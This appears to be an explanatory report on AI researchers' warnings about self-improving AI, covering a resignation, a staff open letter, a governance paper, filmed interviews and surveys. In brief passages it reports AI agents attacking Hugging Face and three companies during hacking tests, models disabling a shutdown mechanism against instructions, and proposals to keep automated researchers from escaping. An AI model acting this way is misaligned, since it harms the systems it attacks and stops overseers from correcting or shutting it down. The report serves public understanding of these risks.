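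On 13 November, Coxon said that a chart Anthropic had shown to investors before its stock market listing had been a major factor in his decision to leave. The chart shows the company's "compute multiplier" for pretraining between July 2024 and October 2026. A multiplier of 4 means Anthropic can train the same model with a quarter of the computing power. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida* (2026) explains that the chart has a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line. Coxon read the curve as "superexponential", meaning that the growth rate is itself rising. He added that AI was about to take over improving the algorithms, and called for a pause in developing the most advanced models in 2027.

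The chart is weak evidence for this. Its vertical axis has no numbers, and according to a footnote, the positions of the points rest on internal approximations and are only illustrative. Omar Khattab, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said the footnote left the chart without content, while a former Anthropic employee called it routine legal wording. Even an accurate curve would not show whether r, the returns to research described earlier, is above 1, because progress also accelerates when a company hires more people and buys more chips. Coxon conceded that the chart did not strictly imply an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. He said he wished he could discuss the absolute figures but would not break his confidentiality agreement.

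Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and Coxon joined protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters who wanted a ban on AI that builds its own successors. He told AFP that Anthropic "should refuse to do RSI". He now plans to work for a non-profit, perhaps on forecasting.

### Is it better to leave or to stay?

Coxon is not sure he was right to resign. At Stanford he said he had been unsure whether he would have "more of an impact by staying and doing safety research", and he did not rule out returning to a laboratory. Ten days later he told AFP that there was probably not enough time for safety research, and that slowing the companies down was "a political problem now, not a technical problem".

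Whether to stay or resign depends largely on which of these views is correct. If researchers can still solve alignment in time, they need access to the most capable models, and much of that access is inside the laboratories. A researcher may achieve more outside, with the freedom to give interviews and join protests, if only governments can slow the race.

That freedom has limits, as Coxon's silence about the figures behind the chart shows. His inside knowledge of Anthropic also stops in September 2026 and will soon be out of date. Hubinger, Marks and Benton spoke bluntly and kept their access. That may be easier at Anthropic, which has long advertised its concern about safety, than it was for the four OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter anonymously. Not everyone who leaves wants a platform. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma wrote that the attention had surprised him and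 that he had only wished to say goodbye before "a period of quiet".

The kind of work a person gives up also matters. A safety researcher who resigns takes away some of the effort that might make AI less dangerous, so the departures Kokotajlo described at OpenAI were a loss even if each was justified. A pretraining researcher stops contributing to the thing he fears, but a rich company can probably replace him. Coxon accepted that his resignation would not slow the race by itself. He urged laboratory researchers, including his former colleagues, to "call for different conditions". Nolan took this as an appeal to follow his lead, but researchers could call for different conditions without resigning.

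Researchers who resign might have more influence if they stayed. Coxon said at Stanford that laboratories give "lip service to slowing down" only to prevent a mass exodus of staff. He gave no evidence for this motive. But if he is right, employees have some power over their companies because they could leave, and each loses that power by leaving.

Shaya Zarkesh, another former Anthropic researcher, makes a different argument for leaving. He joined in October 2024, came to lead an internal research infrastructure team, and left at about the same time as Coxon, partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. He waited until late November to explain why, and in the meantime held hundreds of conversations with staff at other laboratories, people in AI safety and journalists.

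Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, argues that Anthropic uses distrust of its rivals to justify pushing ahead, so its employees have a reason to keep thinking badly of them. Anyone who began to trust OpenAI more would have to ask whether their own work was making the race worse. He writes that he did not fully see his own "motivated reasoning" until he left. If he is right, employees who stay learn more about the models but may judge the company's strategy less well. People who leave are also biased, since they would like to believe they made the right decision.

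According to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese report on Zarkesh's letter, he ends by urging his former colleagues to talk to people elsewhere in the industry. He does not ask them to resign.

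## What have employees asked for in joint letters and papers?

On 28 July 2026, six weeks before he resigned, Coxon joined more than 1,100 other employees of AI companies in signing *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that made a much milder request of the US government. OpenAI had revealed a week earlier that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two months after the letter, 22 authors, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, published a research paper with far more detailed requests.

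### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reprints the whole letter, which is seven sentences long. The signatories start from the leading companies' own belief that they could be close to automating AI research. They see "a real risk" that AI would then improve too quickly for people to understand or control, so society may need the option to buy time. But every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world has no tools for slowing all of them together. The letter ends with a single request, that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

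The signatories do not describe the tools or say who would use them and when. "Pace" could mean anything from a slight delay to a complete halt. Lauren Deason, a Meta engineer who signed, commented that "much more clarity will be needed" about what it means. It is also unclear whether the signatories mean the weak or the strong form of self-improvement. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reported that the letter singles out AI systems that design their own successors, but the letter's text mentions only automated AI research and development, which people might still direct.

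According to Nolan, laboratories want neutral, government-backed guidance for verifying that others have really slowed down and for holding every company to the same rules at the same time. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and told Nolan that they did not want a pause now but wanted to be able to have one later.

All four principles in the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter were demands on the companies. *Pacing the Frontier*, by contrast, asks nothing of its signatories' own employers. It does not ask any laboratory to slow down, publish figures on automation, spend more on safety or protect employees who speak out.

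The signatories describe their request as "building on work already underway to monitor frontier model releases", a phrase that looks aimed at the White House. The Trump administration had spent the previous two months restricting new models. Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to release GPT-5.6 in stages. In thezvi's view, the signatories used the phrase to pitch their request as an extension of existing policy.

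### Who signed it

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures on the first day. The total rose to 1,224 a day later and eventually to 1,386. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the first day's list on the code-sharing site GitHub, akrolsmir (2026) counted 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The other 18 worked elsewhere, including at Thinking Machines, Microsoft and Mistral, but none worked at xAI.

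That evening the researcher Andrew Trask compared the signatures with the number of people on LinkedIn who gave each company as their employer.

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Together | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4% |

These shares are rough estimates. Google's is probably too high, because Trask's headcount seems to cover only Google DeepMind, while the signatories include people from other parts of Google, such as a security officer at Google Cloud. The headcounts also include recruiters and salespeople, few of whom are likely to have signed. The share among researchers could be considerably higher, but nobody can work it out from the list, because hundreds of signatories give no job title and many others call themselves only "member of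 technical staff". People who did not sign may disagree with the letter, may never have seen it, or may want something stronger.

A much larger proportion of senior people signed. The first day's list included Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division, Shengjia Zhao. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer signed, but Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman were not on the list. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* later named Ilya Sutskever among the signatories.

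The list is better evidence of capability staff's views than the replies to Coxon, which came from safety researchers. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, commented that models do more of the work every month and that he was not sure "if or where it tops out". David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was afraid of every path he could see that did not include "a near-future negotiated slowdown".

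Nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories, 267 people, were anonymous and listed only by employer. The organisers knew at least some of the identities they did not print. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon said he had signed with his real name, but that the organisers thought his pseudonym was "cooler". Readers have to trust the organisers about where the anonymous signatories work.

Seventy signatories added comments, which show that people with very different views could accept the wording. Leo Gao of OpenAI thought that people had to slow the race in order to survive. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately, while Joseph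 Krisciunas of OpenAI was wary of how any government might use such a powerful technology. The signatures therefore show how many people wanted the option to slow down, but not how many would use it today.

### A letter that employers could endorse

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI wrote that progress might at some point become so fast that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic pointed to its research on recursive self-improvement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, according to Altman, OpenAI also helped shape the letter's language.

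Chief scientists help decide how fast a laboratory automates its research, so their signatures make it hard to dismiss the fear as one that only outsiders or a few unhappy employees hold. In 2023, the heads of the leading laboratories signed a statement about extinction but not the letter that called for a pause. This time, senior figures asked for the means to slow down. But OpenAI's involvement makes it hard to tell which of the letter's compromises came from the staff and which from the company. Most employees probably took little risk by signing a letter their employer supported, though the 267 who stayed anonymous may have thought the risk was greater.

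Such a letter also requires little of the companies. A commenter on thezvi's post argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return. This letter was aimed at US policy instead, and the commenter doubted that the government would cede decisions about a key military technology to international bodies.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, called the letter progress but accused its signatories of "softpedaling". The letter opens with the dramatically better future that AI could help create. Soares compared this to engineers introducing a bridge that might collapse by praising the better commutes it could bring. He would have asked for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". thezvi also preferred that wording,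 but thought many fewer people would have signed a letter that used the word "stop".

The signatories mainly answer that no company can escape the prisoner's dilemma by itself. Geoff Penington of OpenAI and Stephanie Chan of Google added that antitrust law makes it harder for rivals to agree on a common pace. Other signatories thought the signatures themselves would help. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at different laboratories, and in the United States and China, see that the others also want to slow down. John Schulman, now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, made a similar point, but also wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government became involved.

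This is a good reason not to ask a single company to slow down, but it does not explain why the letter asks for nothing that a company could do alone, such as publishing how much of its research AI carries out. Anthropic showed that such steps were possible in September, when it promised, without waiting for its rivals, to accept embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside a laboratory with access to its models and records). The letter could still be expensive for the companies if governments build and use the tools it describes.

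### The argument of the September paper

On 28 September, Alan Chan and colleagues published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Chan, the lead author, is a research fellow at GovAI, an AI governance think tank. Most of the 22 authors are academics or policy researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Authors from companies include Pachocki of OpenAI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. The economist Anton Korinek has posts at both Anthropic and the University of Virginia. Dawn Song, who signed *Pacing the Frontier* as a vice president at Meta, is listed only under her university. Pachocki and Clark also signed that letter.

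The paper argues that AI is on course to do most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. It then asks whether the resulting feedback would be strong enough to overcome the obstacles described earlier.

The earliest date they give is mid-2028, by which time "some tentative extrapolations" suggest that AI will be able to complete research projects lasting months. The extrapolations are based on data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, then estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time. That length doubled about every seven months at first, and has doubled about every three months since 2024.

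As an illustration, if the best models could manage tasks of one working day in September 2026 and that length doubled every three months, they would reach 128 working days, or about six months of work, by June 2028. If it doubled every seven months, they would reach only eight working days. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the recent rate continuing. People would also still have to catch the failures of a system that succeeds half the time.

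The paper also estimates how quickly AI software might improve after full automation. It averages Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI research, which gives an r of about 1.4. At that value, each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of advances at the current rate would take about five weeks.

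That calculation does not account for any shortage of computing power or data, and the estimates of r are very uncertain. Their 90% credible intervals, which have a 90% chance of containing the true value if the model is right, are about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of the three include values below the threshold of 1.

Data may be a serious obstacle in some fields. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers already work around this by having models learn from their own successful attempts. The method also suits AI research, because an agent can change a program and quickly measure whether it runs better. It suits biology less well, because experiments are slow and expensive. AI might therefore become superhuman at AI research well before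 it does in biology, which would give society more time to respond.

The paper concludes that there is "a coherent pathway" to an intelligence explosion, but that automation has not yet raised productivity enough to start one, although newer systems are probably getting close. In the news article *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) first reported that the paper's authors predict self-improving AI "will create" an explosion, and only later explained that they consider it far from certain.

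### What the paper recommends

The authors want governments to see what is happening inside the companies, to be able to slow it down, and to prepare for the consequences. They phrase most of their proposals as steps policymakers "should consider".

Companies would have to give governments a better view of their research by sending standardised reports to officials and outside auditors. The reports would cover how much of the research AI does, how quickly algorithms are improving, what holds progress back, and how companies divide their research spending. Companies would also describe how they supervise AI systems used in research, and report incidents. Governments would fund independent measurement as well. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) had already argued in March, in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, that existing data, which come mostly from capability tests, may not reflect how much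 automation is taking place.

Independent evaluators could also test the most capable systems before a company starts using them internally, and auditors or supervisors could work inside some companies. The paper compares these on-site roles with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises banks. It proposes concentrating the strictest rules on companies whose systems are the most capable at AI research.

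Several proposals would let governments control the speed of automated research:

- A company might have to meet conditions before it continued, such as adequate safety measures, consultation with a wider range of people, or a limit on how much capabilities may increase within a given period.
- Governments would develop ways to verify that companies and countries are keeping to any future agreement on pacing.
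- Officials would oversee data centres that run automated research, and plan with their operators how to pause particular workloads in an emergency.
- Certain tests and uses of automated researchers would have to take place on isolated networks, so that a system could not escape or copy itself elsewhere.

Governments could also use tax incentives, prizes, computing power or promises to buy the results to direct more research towards alignment or treatments for neglected diseases. The paper suggests that countries reduce the risk of conflict by sharing information about incidents, agreeing to report early signs of an intelligence explosion and negotiating limits on destabilising systems. It also recommends that they make clear whether they would try to deter a rival from expanding automated research, and that they rehearse such a crisis in war games.

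The remaining proposals are meant to help society adapt. Governments would write emergency plans for mass job losses, international instability and loss of control, and would use AI to respond faster. Safeguards would keep governments' own use of AI within the law, and civil society would have timely access to AI systems that can help detect abuses. The proposals also include more spending on medical defences. Even if AI speeds up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient.

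Chan and colleagues accept that governments could misuse some of these powers, for instance by slowing down every company except a favourite. They want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges, but their plan does not specify a trigger. They admit in a note that defining an intelligence explosion precisely is a task for future research.

### Why Chan wants tests before internal use

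At a briefing in Washington the day after publication, Chan said he did not want to leave safety testing to the companies because "we can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He said the models laboratories use internally before release may not have gone through much safety testing. He added that, judging from recent incidents, the evaluations companies publish before a release may not reflect how they have used the model.

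Chan thought missing safeguards might have contributed to some of the incidents, though he did not name one. OpenAI has said it deliberately left safeguards off during the test in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic has said its models were running without their usual safety monitoring when they hacked three companies. But both cases were tests of hacking ability, in which a developer has a reason to remove restrictions. They do not show that laboratories also switch safeguards off in everyday research.

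Even with complete access to a laboratory, embedded auditors would also need a dependable way to read what its agents had done. Chan described the AI tools that investigators used to review the Hugging Face agents' records as "super, super unreliable".

### How the two documents differ

| | *Pacing the Frontier* | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | The US government | Policymakers in general, with many American examples |
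| Demand | Support for developing tools to pace AI | Compulsory reporting, outside audits, ways to constrain research, and preparation for the effects |
| Evidence offered | The companies' own expectations | Published measurements, economic models and recent incidents |
| Commitment | Accepts that slowing down may become necessary | Wants reporting rules urgently, and other measures ready for use |

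The paper's evidence is much stronger, but its figures on automation come largely from Anthropic and OpenAI, and outsiders cannot fully check them. This is a good argument for compulsory reporting. The comments on the letter add first-hand accounts of daily work, which the paper lacks. Alex Cloud of Anthropic still directs his research, but he wrote that he now gives Claude high-level instructions and it runs experiments for him, whereas a year earlier he had written his own code.

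Neither document binds the companies whose staff signed it. Pachocki and Clark put their names to proposals for laws that would restrict their employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, but the companies do not have to support such laws. The day after the paper appeared, both companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety at the White House.

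## What does the video testimony project From Inside show?

On 29 September 2026, the day of the White House accord, Reuters reported on From Inside, a website of filmed interviews with current and former laboratory staff. Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, recorded the interviews and shared them exclusively with Reuters. The Jerusalem Post's copy of the Reuters story, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, describes the project as an attempt to reach the public directly, beyond "the echo chamber of social media".

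### How Palisade chose its witnesses

Palisade recorded 22 interviews and at first published 12, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the project from smartmania.cz. Palisade approached people through its own contacts. On the website, it admits that the sample is not representative, that most of those who agreed had something to say, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

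All 12 work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. News reports on the project name seven of them.

| Participant | Connection with frontier laboratories | Current role elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe | Alignment research engineer at OpenAI | |
| Neel Nanda | Research scientist at Google DeepMind, formerly at Anthropic | |
| Mary Phuong | Works at Google DeepMind | |
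| Rosie Campbell | Policy researcher at OpenAI until 2024 | Managing director of Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems might have moral status |
| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly at OpenAI and DeepMind | Co-founder and chief scientist of the non-profit Resolution |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI until 2024 | Leads the AI Futures Project |
| Jeffrey Ladish | Formerly at Anthropic | Executive director of Palisade Research |

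The interviewers asked participants why they stay at frontier laboratories. Nanda answered that he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced the risks. Participants also discussed whether their warnings are marketing, and several spoke about extinction.

What people say in the videos depends partly on the exact questions. A person asked to estimate the chance that AI will kill everyone will probably give a number, but the same person might talk about surveillance or their manager if asked what worries them most at work. Editing can also reduce a long, hesitant conversation to a few confident minutes. The full list of questions and the uncut recordings would show how much the questions and editing shaped the testimony.

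### How likely do they think extinction is?

Irving put the chance of human extinction at about half, comparing it to a coin toss. Nanda said it was at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high". The two estimates are compatible because Nanda gave only a minimum. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was for the next decade, but smartmania.cz gives no period for Irving's or Nanda's, which makes them harder to compare with his. If Nanda meant any time in the future, his 10% is a less alarming claim than Hubinger's.

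Researchers who give the same number can also disagree about the risk behind it. If only a superintelligent system could cause extinction, the overall chance of extinction is the chance that somebody builds one multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. For Irving's 50%, both have to be at least 50%. A figure of 10% could mean that superintelligence is certain to arrive and has a one in ten chance of killing everyone, or that it has a one in five chance of arriving and would then have a one in two chance of killing everyone. Two researchers could therefore agree on 10% and still disagree about whether to concentrate on making such a system safe or on making sure that nobody builds it.

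Kokotajlo reportedly said that superintelligence, if it arrived, would have almost godlike power and that probably nobody would control it. Two months later, he discussed timing in a podcast with the AI researcher Ege Erdil. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo thinks it more than 50% likely that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil puts this at around 20%. Neither figure is a probability of extinction. The two men also discussed how well such systems would treat people.

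Ceron Uribe said it was "anybody's guess" whether AI would cure cancer, take every job or kill everyone, and he gave no percentage. His may be the most accurate answer, since nobody has a tested method for calculating these odds.

### What they say about the laboratories

Participants said that laboratories celebrate employees who build new models more than those who urge caution. Ceron Uribe thought developers should be taking very careful steps but were instead "racing each other, kind of blindfolded". Campbell said that OpenAI had become more siloed before she left in 2024, and that it had become harder to influence the direction of the technology. She also criticised the constant reorganisations at some laboratories.

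These claims deserve more weight than the probabilities, because employees can observe how their company treats people and who has access to what information. Outsiders can also partly check the claims. OpenAI's breakup of its Superalignment team in May 2024 fits Campbell's account of repeated reorganisation. Figures on promotions and pay would show whether laboratories reward model builders more, but the companies would have to release them.

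Silos can also form for innocent reasons, such as when a growing company divides into teams or limits what each team can see because it fears spies or leaks. The tighter security that Aschenbrenner wanted would probably mean more silos. They still make automated research harder to oversee, because safety staff cannot judge the risks of experiments they do not know about. But Campbell's account is two years old and describes OpenAI before it had anything it called an automated research intern.

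Reuters presented the videos as warnings about self-improving AI. It took recursive self-improvement to mean that models keep learning and acquiring new skills with almost no human help. This is similar to the strong form in that it leaves people out, but a system could keep learning on its own without ever designing a successor. The remarks Reuters quoted from Nanda and Ceron Uribe are about AI development in general. The comments that Alex Cloud and Nicholas Joseph of Anthropic attached to *Pacing the Frontier* are more informative about how much of the research is already done by AI.

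### What they want done

Ladish said he left Anthropic because AI development needs real government oversight. Kokotajlo said that an uncontrolled superintelligence must not be allowed to arrive. In a separate interview with Reuters, Irving said he wanted the companies to "just slow down" and argued that they exaggerate how much slowing down depends on agreement with their rivals.

Ladish demands that governments act, and Irving demands that the companies act without waiting. The participants' estimates of the danger do not establish which policy would reduce it. A viewer who distrusts governments, for example, could accept Irving's estimate of the odds of extinction and reject Ladish's remedy.

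None of these demands, as reported, includes a mechanism. Chan and colleagues had published their detailed proposals the day before. Anyone persuaded by the videos would have to look to those proposals, or similar ones, for a policy to support.

### What a filmed interview adds

In an interview, each person speaks only for themselves and has time to give reasons, while an open letter has to use words that all its signatories can accept. For example, Nanda signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024, which listed loss of control among several risks but included no estimate of how likely it was. On film, he gave his own estimate and explained why he continues to work at Google DeepMind.

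A named person on camera is also easier to hold to account than the Gladstone report's sources or the anonymous signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*. Anyone can compare what Nanda, Phuong and Ceron Uribe said with what they do next. If Nanda stopped believing that his work reduced the risks and stayed anyway, he would be breaking a standard he set for himself in public.

But employees who expect to lose influence by speaking out, as many of Gladstone's sources did, are unlikely to agree to a filmed interview. People who do agree are more likely to have already left, as four of the seven named participants had, or to feel secure enough to take the risk. Filming may therefore exclude the employees with the most recent and most damaging information.

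The third advantage is that video may reach a wider audience. Coxon and his colleagues argued on X, and the letter was written for the US government, but people who read neither may still watch someone explain their job and their fears. Palisade had tried to reach this audience before. According to *New video from Palisade Research*, Palisade's science communication lead, Petr Lebedev, had made a long video on the history of AI and why nobody understands how modern systems work. He wanted it to be entertaining and not feel like a typical AI safety video.

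Irving told Reuters he took part because he thought the risk was "ramping up pretty fast" and believed he and others in the field had a duty to be direct about it.

### Who is missing

Palisade's method selects strongly for people who are more worried than laboratory staff in general. Its contacts are likely to include many people who share its concerns, and those with a warning to give had more reason to accept an invitation. Safety staff, who study risks for a living, are also overrepresented. The average of the participants' estimates would therefore be a very poor guide to what the typical employee thinks.

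Irving, who has worked at two frontier laboratories, considers extinction as likely as not. This is significant despite the selection effect, because one interview is enough to show that an informed person holds this view. Finding out how many others agree would require a survey of people chosen without regard to their opinions.

None of the 12 participants in From Inside works at Anthropic now. Ladish and Nanda are former employees, and Nanda had already moved to Google DeepMind by 2024. The project therefore provides almost no evidence about current conditions at the company. Anthropic staff provided nearly half of the first day's signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*, and three of them publicly supported Coxon, so a lack of worried employees evidently doesn't explain the absence of current staff.

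Ladish also runs the organisation that made the videos, as The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food* notes. smartmania.cz identifies him only as a former Anthropic employee, so its readers could easily mistake him for an independent witness.

Palisade studies the capabilities and motivations of AI systems to understand how people might permanently lose control of them. In its best-known work, on what it calls shutdown resistance, language models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism even though researchers had told them to allow the shutdown. On the From Inside website, Palisade says it broadly agrees with Coxon.

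Palisade can collect honest testimony despite its strong opinion. The project is more credible if it also publishes answers that don't suit Palisade, and it has published at least one, in which Phuong told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. But the press coverage doesn't report any of the seven as considering the danger small. The comments on *Pacing the Frontier* were more varied and included doubts about both the danger and the remedy. Palisade could reduce doubts about the project by releasing the other ten interviews and reporting how many people declined to take part, and why.

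### How the press presented it

Reuters began its story with the complaint that companies were doing too little to protect the world from self-improving AI. The Jerusalem Post went further in its headline, claiming the companies were "ignoring potentially disastrous risks". That is an overstatement, since OpenAI pays Ceron Uribe to work on alignment. In the caption to its top photograph, the newspaper dismissed the "robot apocalypse" and called biased data the real danger, the opposite of what the people in the story were saying.

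The Czech site smartmania.cz put the possibility of human extinction in its headline. It took Kokotajlo's remark about godlike power from a report on the American technology site The Verge. But it also reported how Palisade had found the participants and that the sample was not representative, which makes the article more useful than its headline suggests.

Most people who know of From Inside probably heard about it through articles like these. They would have read a percentage and a sentence or two from each person, but not the longer reasoning that distinguishes an interview from a post.

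Reuters wrote that executives had tried to ease such concerns and that President Trump was pressing for the United States to keep its technological lead over China. The website smartmania.cz reports no reply to the videos from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

No viewing figures for the videos appear to be public, and nothing suggests an audience close to the 159 million views of Coxon's post. The London-based newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat published the Reuters story in Arabic, so the news reached readers outside the English-speaking technology press, but that shows editors' interest rather than how many people watched. The timing cannot have helped, as the videos had to compete with the White House accord, the paper by Chan and colleagues, and OpenAI's announcement the day before that it was holding back a more powerful model.

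## How widely do AI researchers share these fears?

The speakers in From Inside and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* all chose to come forward. Surveys can also reach researchers who did not, and the largest suggests that serious worry about AI is common in the field. In December 2024, the Berkeley research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a comparable loss of human power. About half of those who answered put the chance at 10% or more. But only a tenth of the people invited replied, the question did not mention self-improving AI, and frontier laboratory staff were probably underrepresented.

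### The AI Impacts survey

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The group published the latest results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's Hungarian report on the results, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them, after removing people it had invited by mistake.

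The survey's best-known question is how likely progress in AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) records this wording for the 2023 edition, and Portfolio describes the 2024 question in the same terms. The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, and the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%.

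The mean barely moved, so the doubling of the median may overstate how much opinion changed. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers. If many answers are 5% or 10%, a modest change of opinion, or a slightly different group of respondents, can move the median from one to the other.

AI Impacts also asked two variants of the question. Across all three versions, 51% of the 1,489 respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. These high estimates pull the mean well above the median.

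According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines about the 2023 edition reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The headlines omitted half the question, which also covered people surviving but permanently losing control of their future, so a respondent who expected only that would also give a high number. The question quoted above also has no deadline, so a median of 10% is a much weaker claim than Hubinger's figure for extinction within a decade.

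Portfolio gives no result on an intelligence explosion. The risk estimates cover any way AI might bring about such an outcome, so they cannot show how many researchers fear self-improvement in particular.

Small changes in a question can also alter the answers a great deal. Respondents' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 edition and 2047 in the 2023 edition. But when AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. The definitions differ somewhat, but a machine that can do every task should be able to do almost every job, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap. Estimates of extinction deserve at least as much caution, since nobody has experience of it to draw on.

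### What the other 90% might think

Nonresponse is a bigger problem. Suppose a survey invites 1,000 researchers, 100 answer, and 50 of those put the risk at 10% or more. Without assumptions about the 900 who did not answer, the share of all 1,000 who put the risk that high could be anywhere from 5%, if none of the 900 do, to 95%, if all of them do.

| Share of non-respondents who put the risk at 10% or more | Share of everyone invited |
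|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| A quarter | 27.5% |
| Half | 50% |
| Three quarters | 72.5% |
| All | 95% |

Neither extreme is plausible, because all 900 people who didn't answer would have to agree with one another while the 100 who did split evenly. The second row is quite possible, because worried researchers may be keener to fill in a long questionnaire about the future of AI. If non-respondents were half as likely to give a high estimate, the share of AI researchers giving one would be little more than a quarter, not half. The survey could also understate concern, for instance if the researchers closest to the most capable systems were too busy to reply or not allowed to.

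*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' paper on the 2023 edition of the survey, describes steps taken to reduce bias and tests for differences in who took part. Such tests can show whether, say, students replied more often than professors, but not what people who never replied believe. Grace nevertheless argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings about the method have led people to underestimate how robust the survey is.

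Before a public event at Harvard University, the organisers of a study asked the audience an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. The mean answer was 50.5%, about three times that of the researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to self-selection. But the audience also came from a different population, chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later, so how much of the gap is due to self-selection is unknown.

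### How the risk ranks among other worries

Even researchers who take extinction seriously often worry more about other risks. Asked about the next 30 years, 83% of the 2024 respondents considered the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, a substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion and 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words.

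In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists each picked the three of 24 risks that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power, with 23.5%.

These findings are compatible with a median of 10%. Someone can believe that AI has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe and still name deepfakes first, because deepfakes already exist. But the findings do set Coxon apart from most of the field, since he gave up his job over a danger that many of his peers would rank below others.

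Researchers also disagree about what to do. AI Impacts asked them which speed of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Of those surveyed, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one, and 29% the current speed. Support for a much slower pace rose from 5% to 9% between the survey's two latest editions. Researchers agreed more about safety research, which 72% wanted to expand.

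Findings on AI's benefits vary just as widely. In a 2025 survey by the American pollster Pew Research Center, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 33% of practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact. The two studies differed in their respondents and questions, so the gap need not mean that opinion has soured.

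### Interviews about automated AI research

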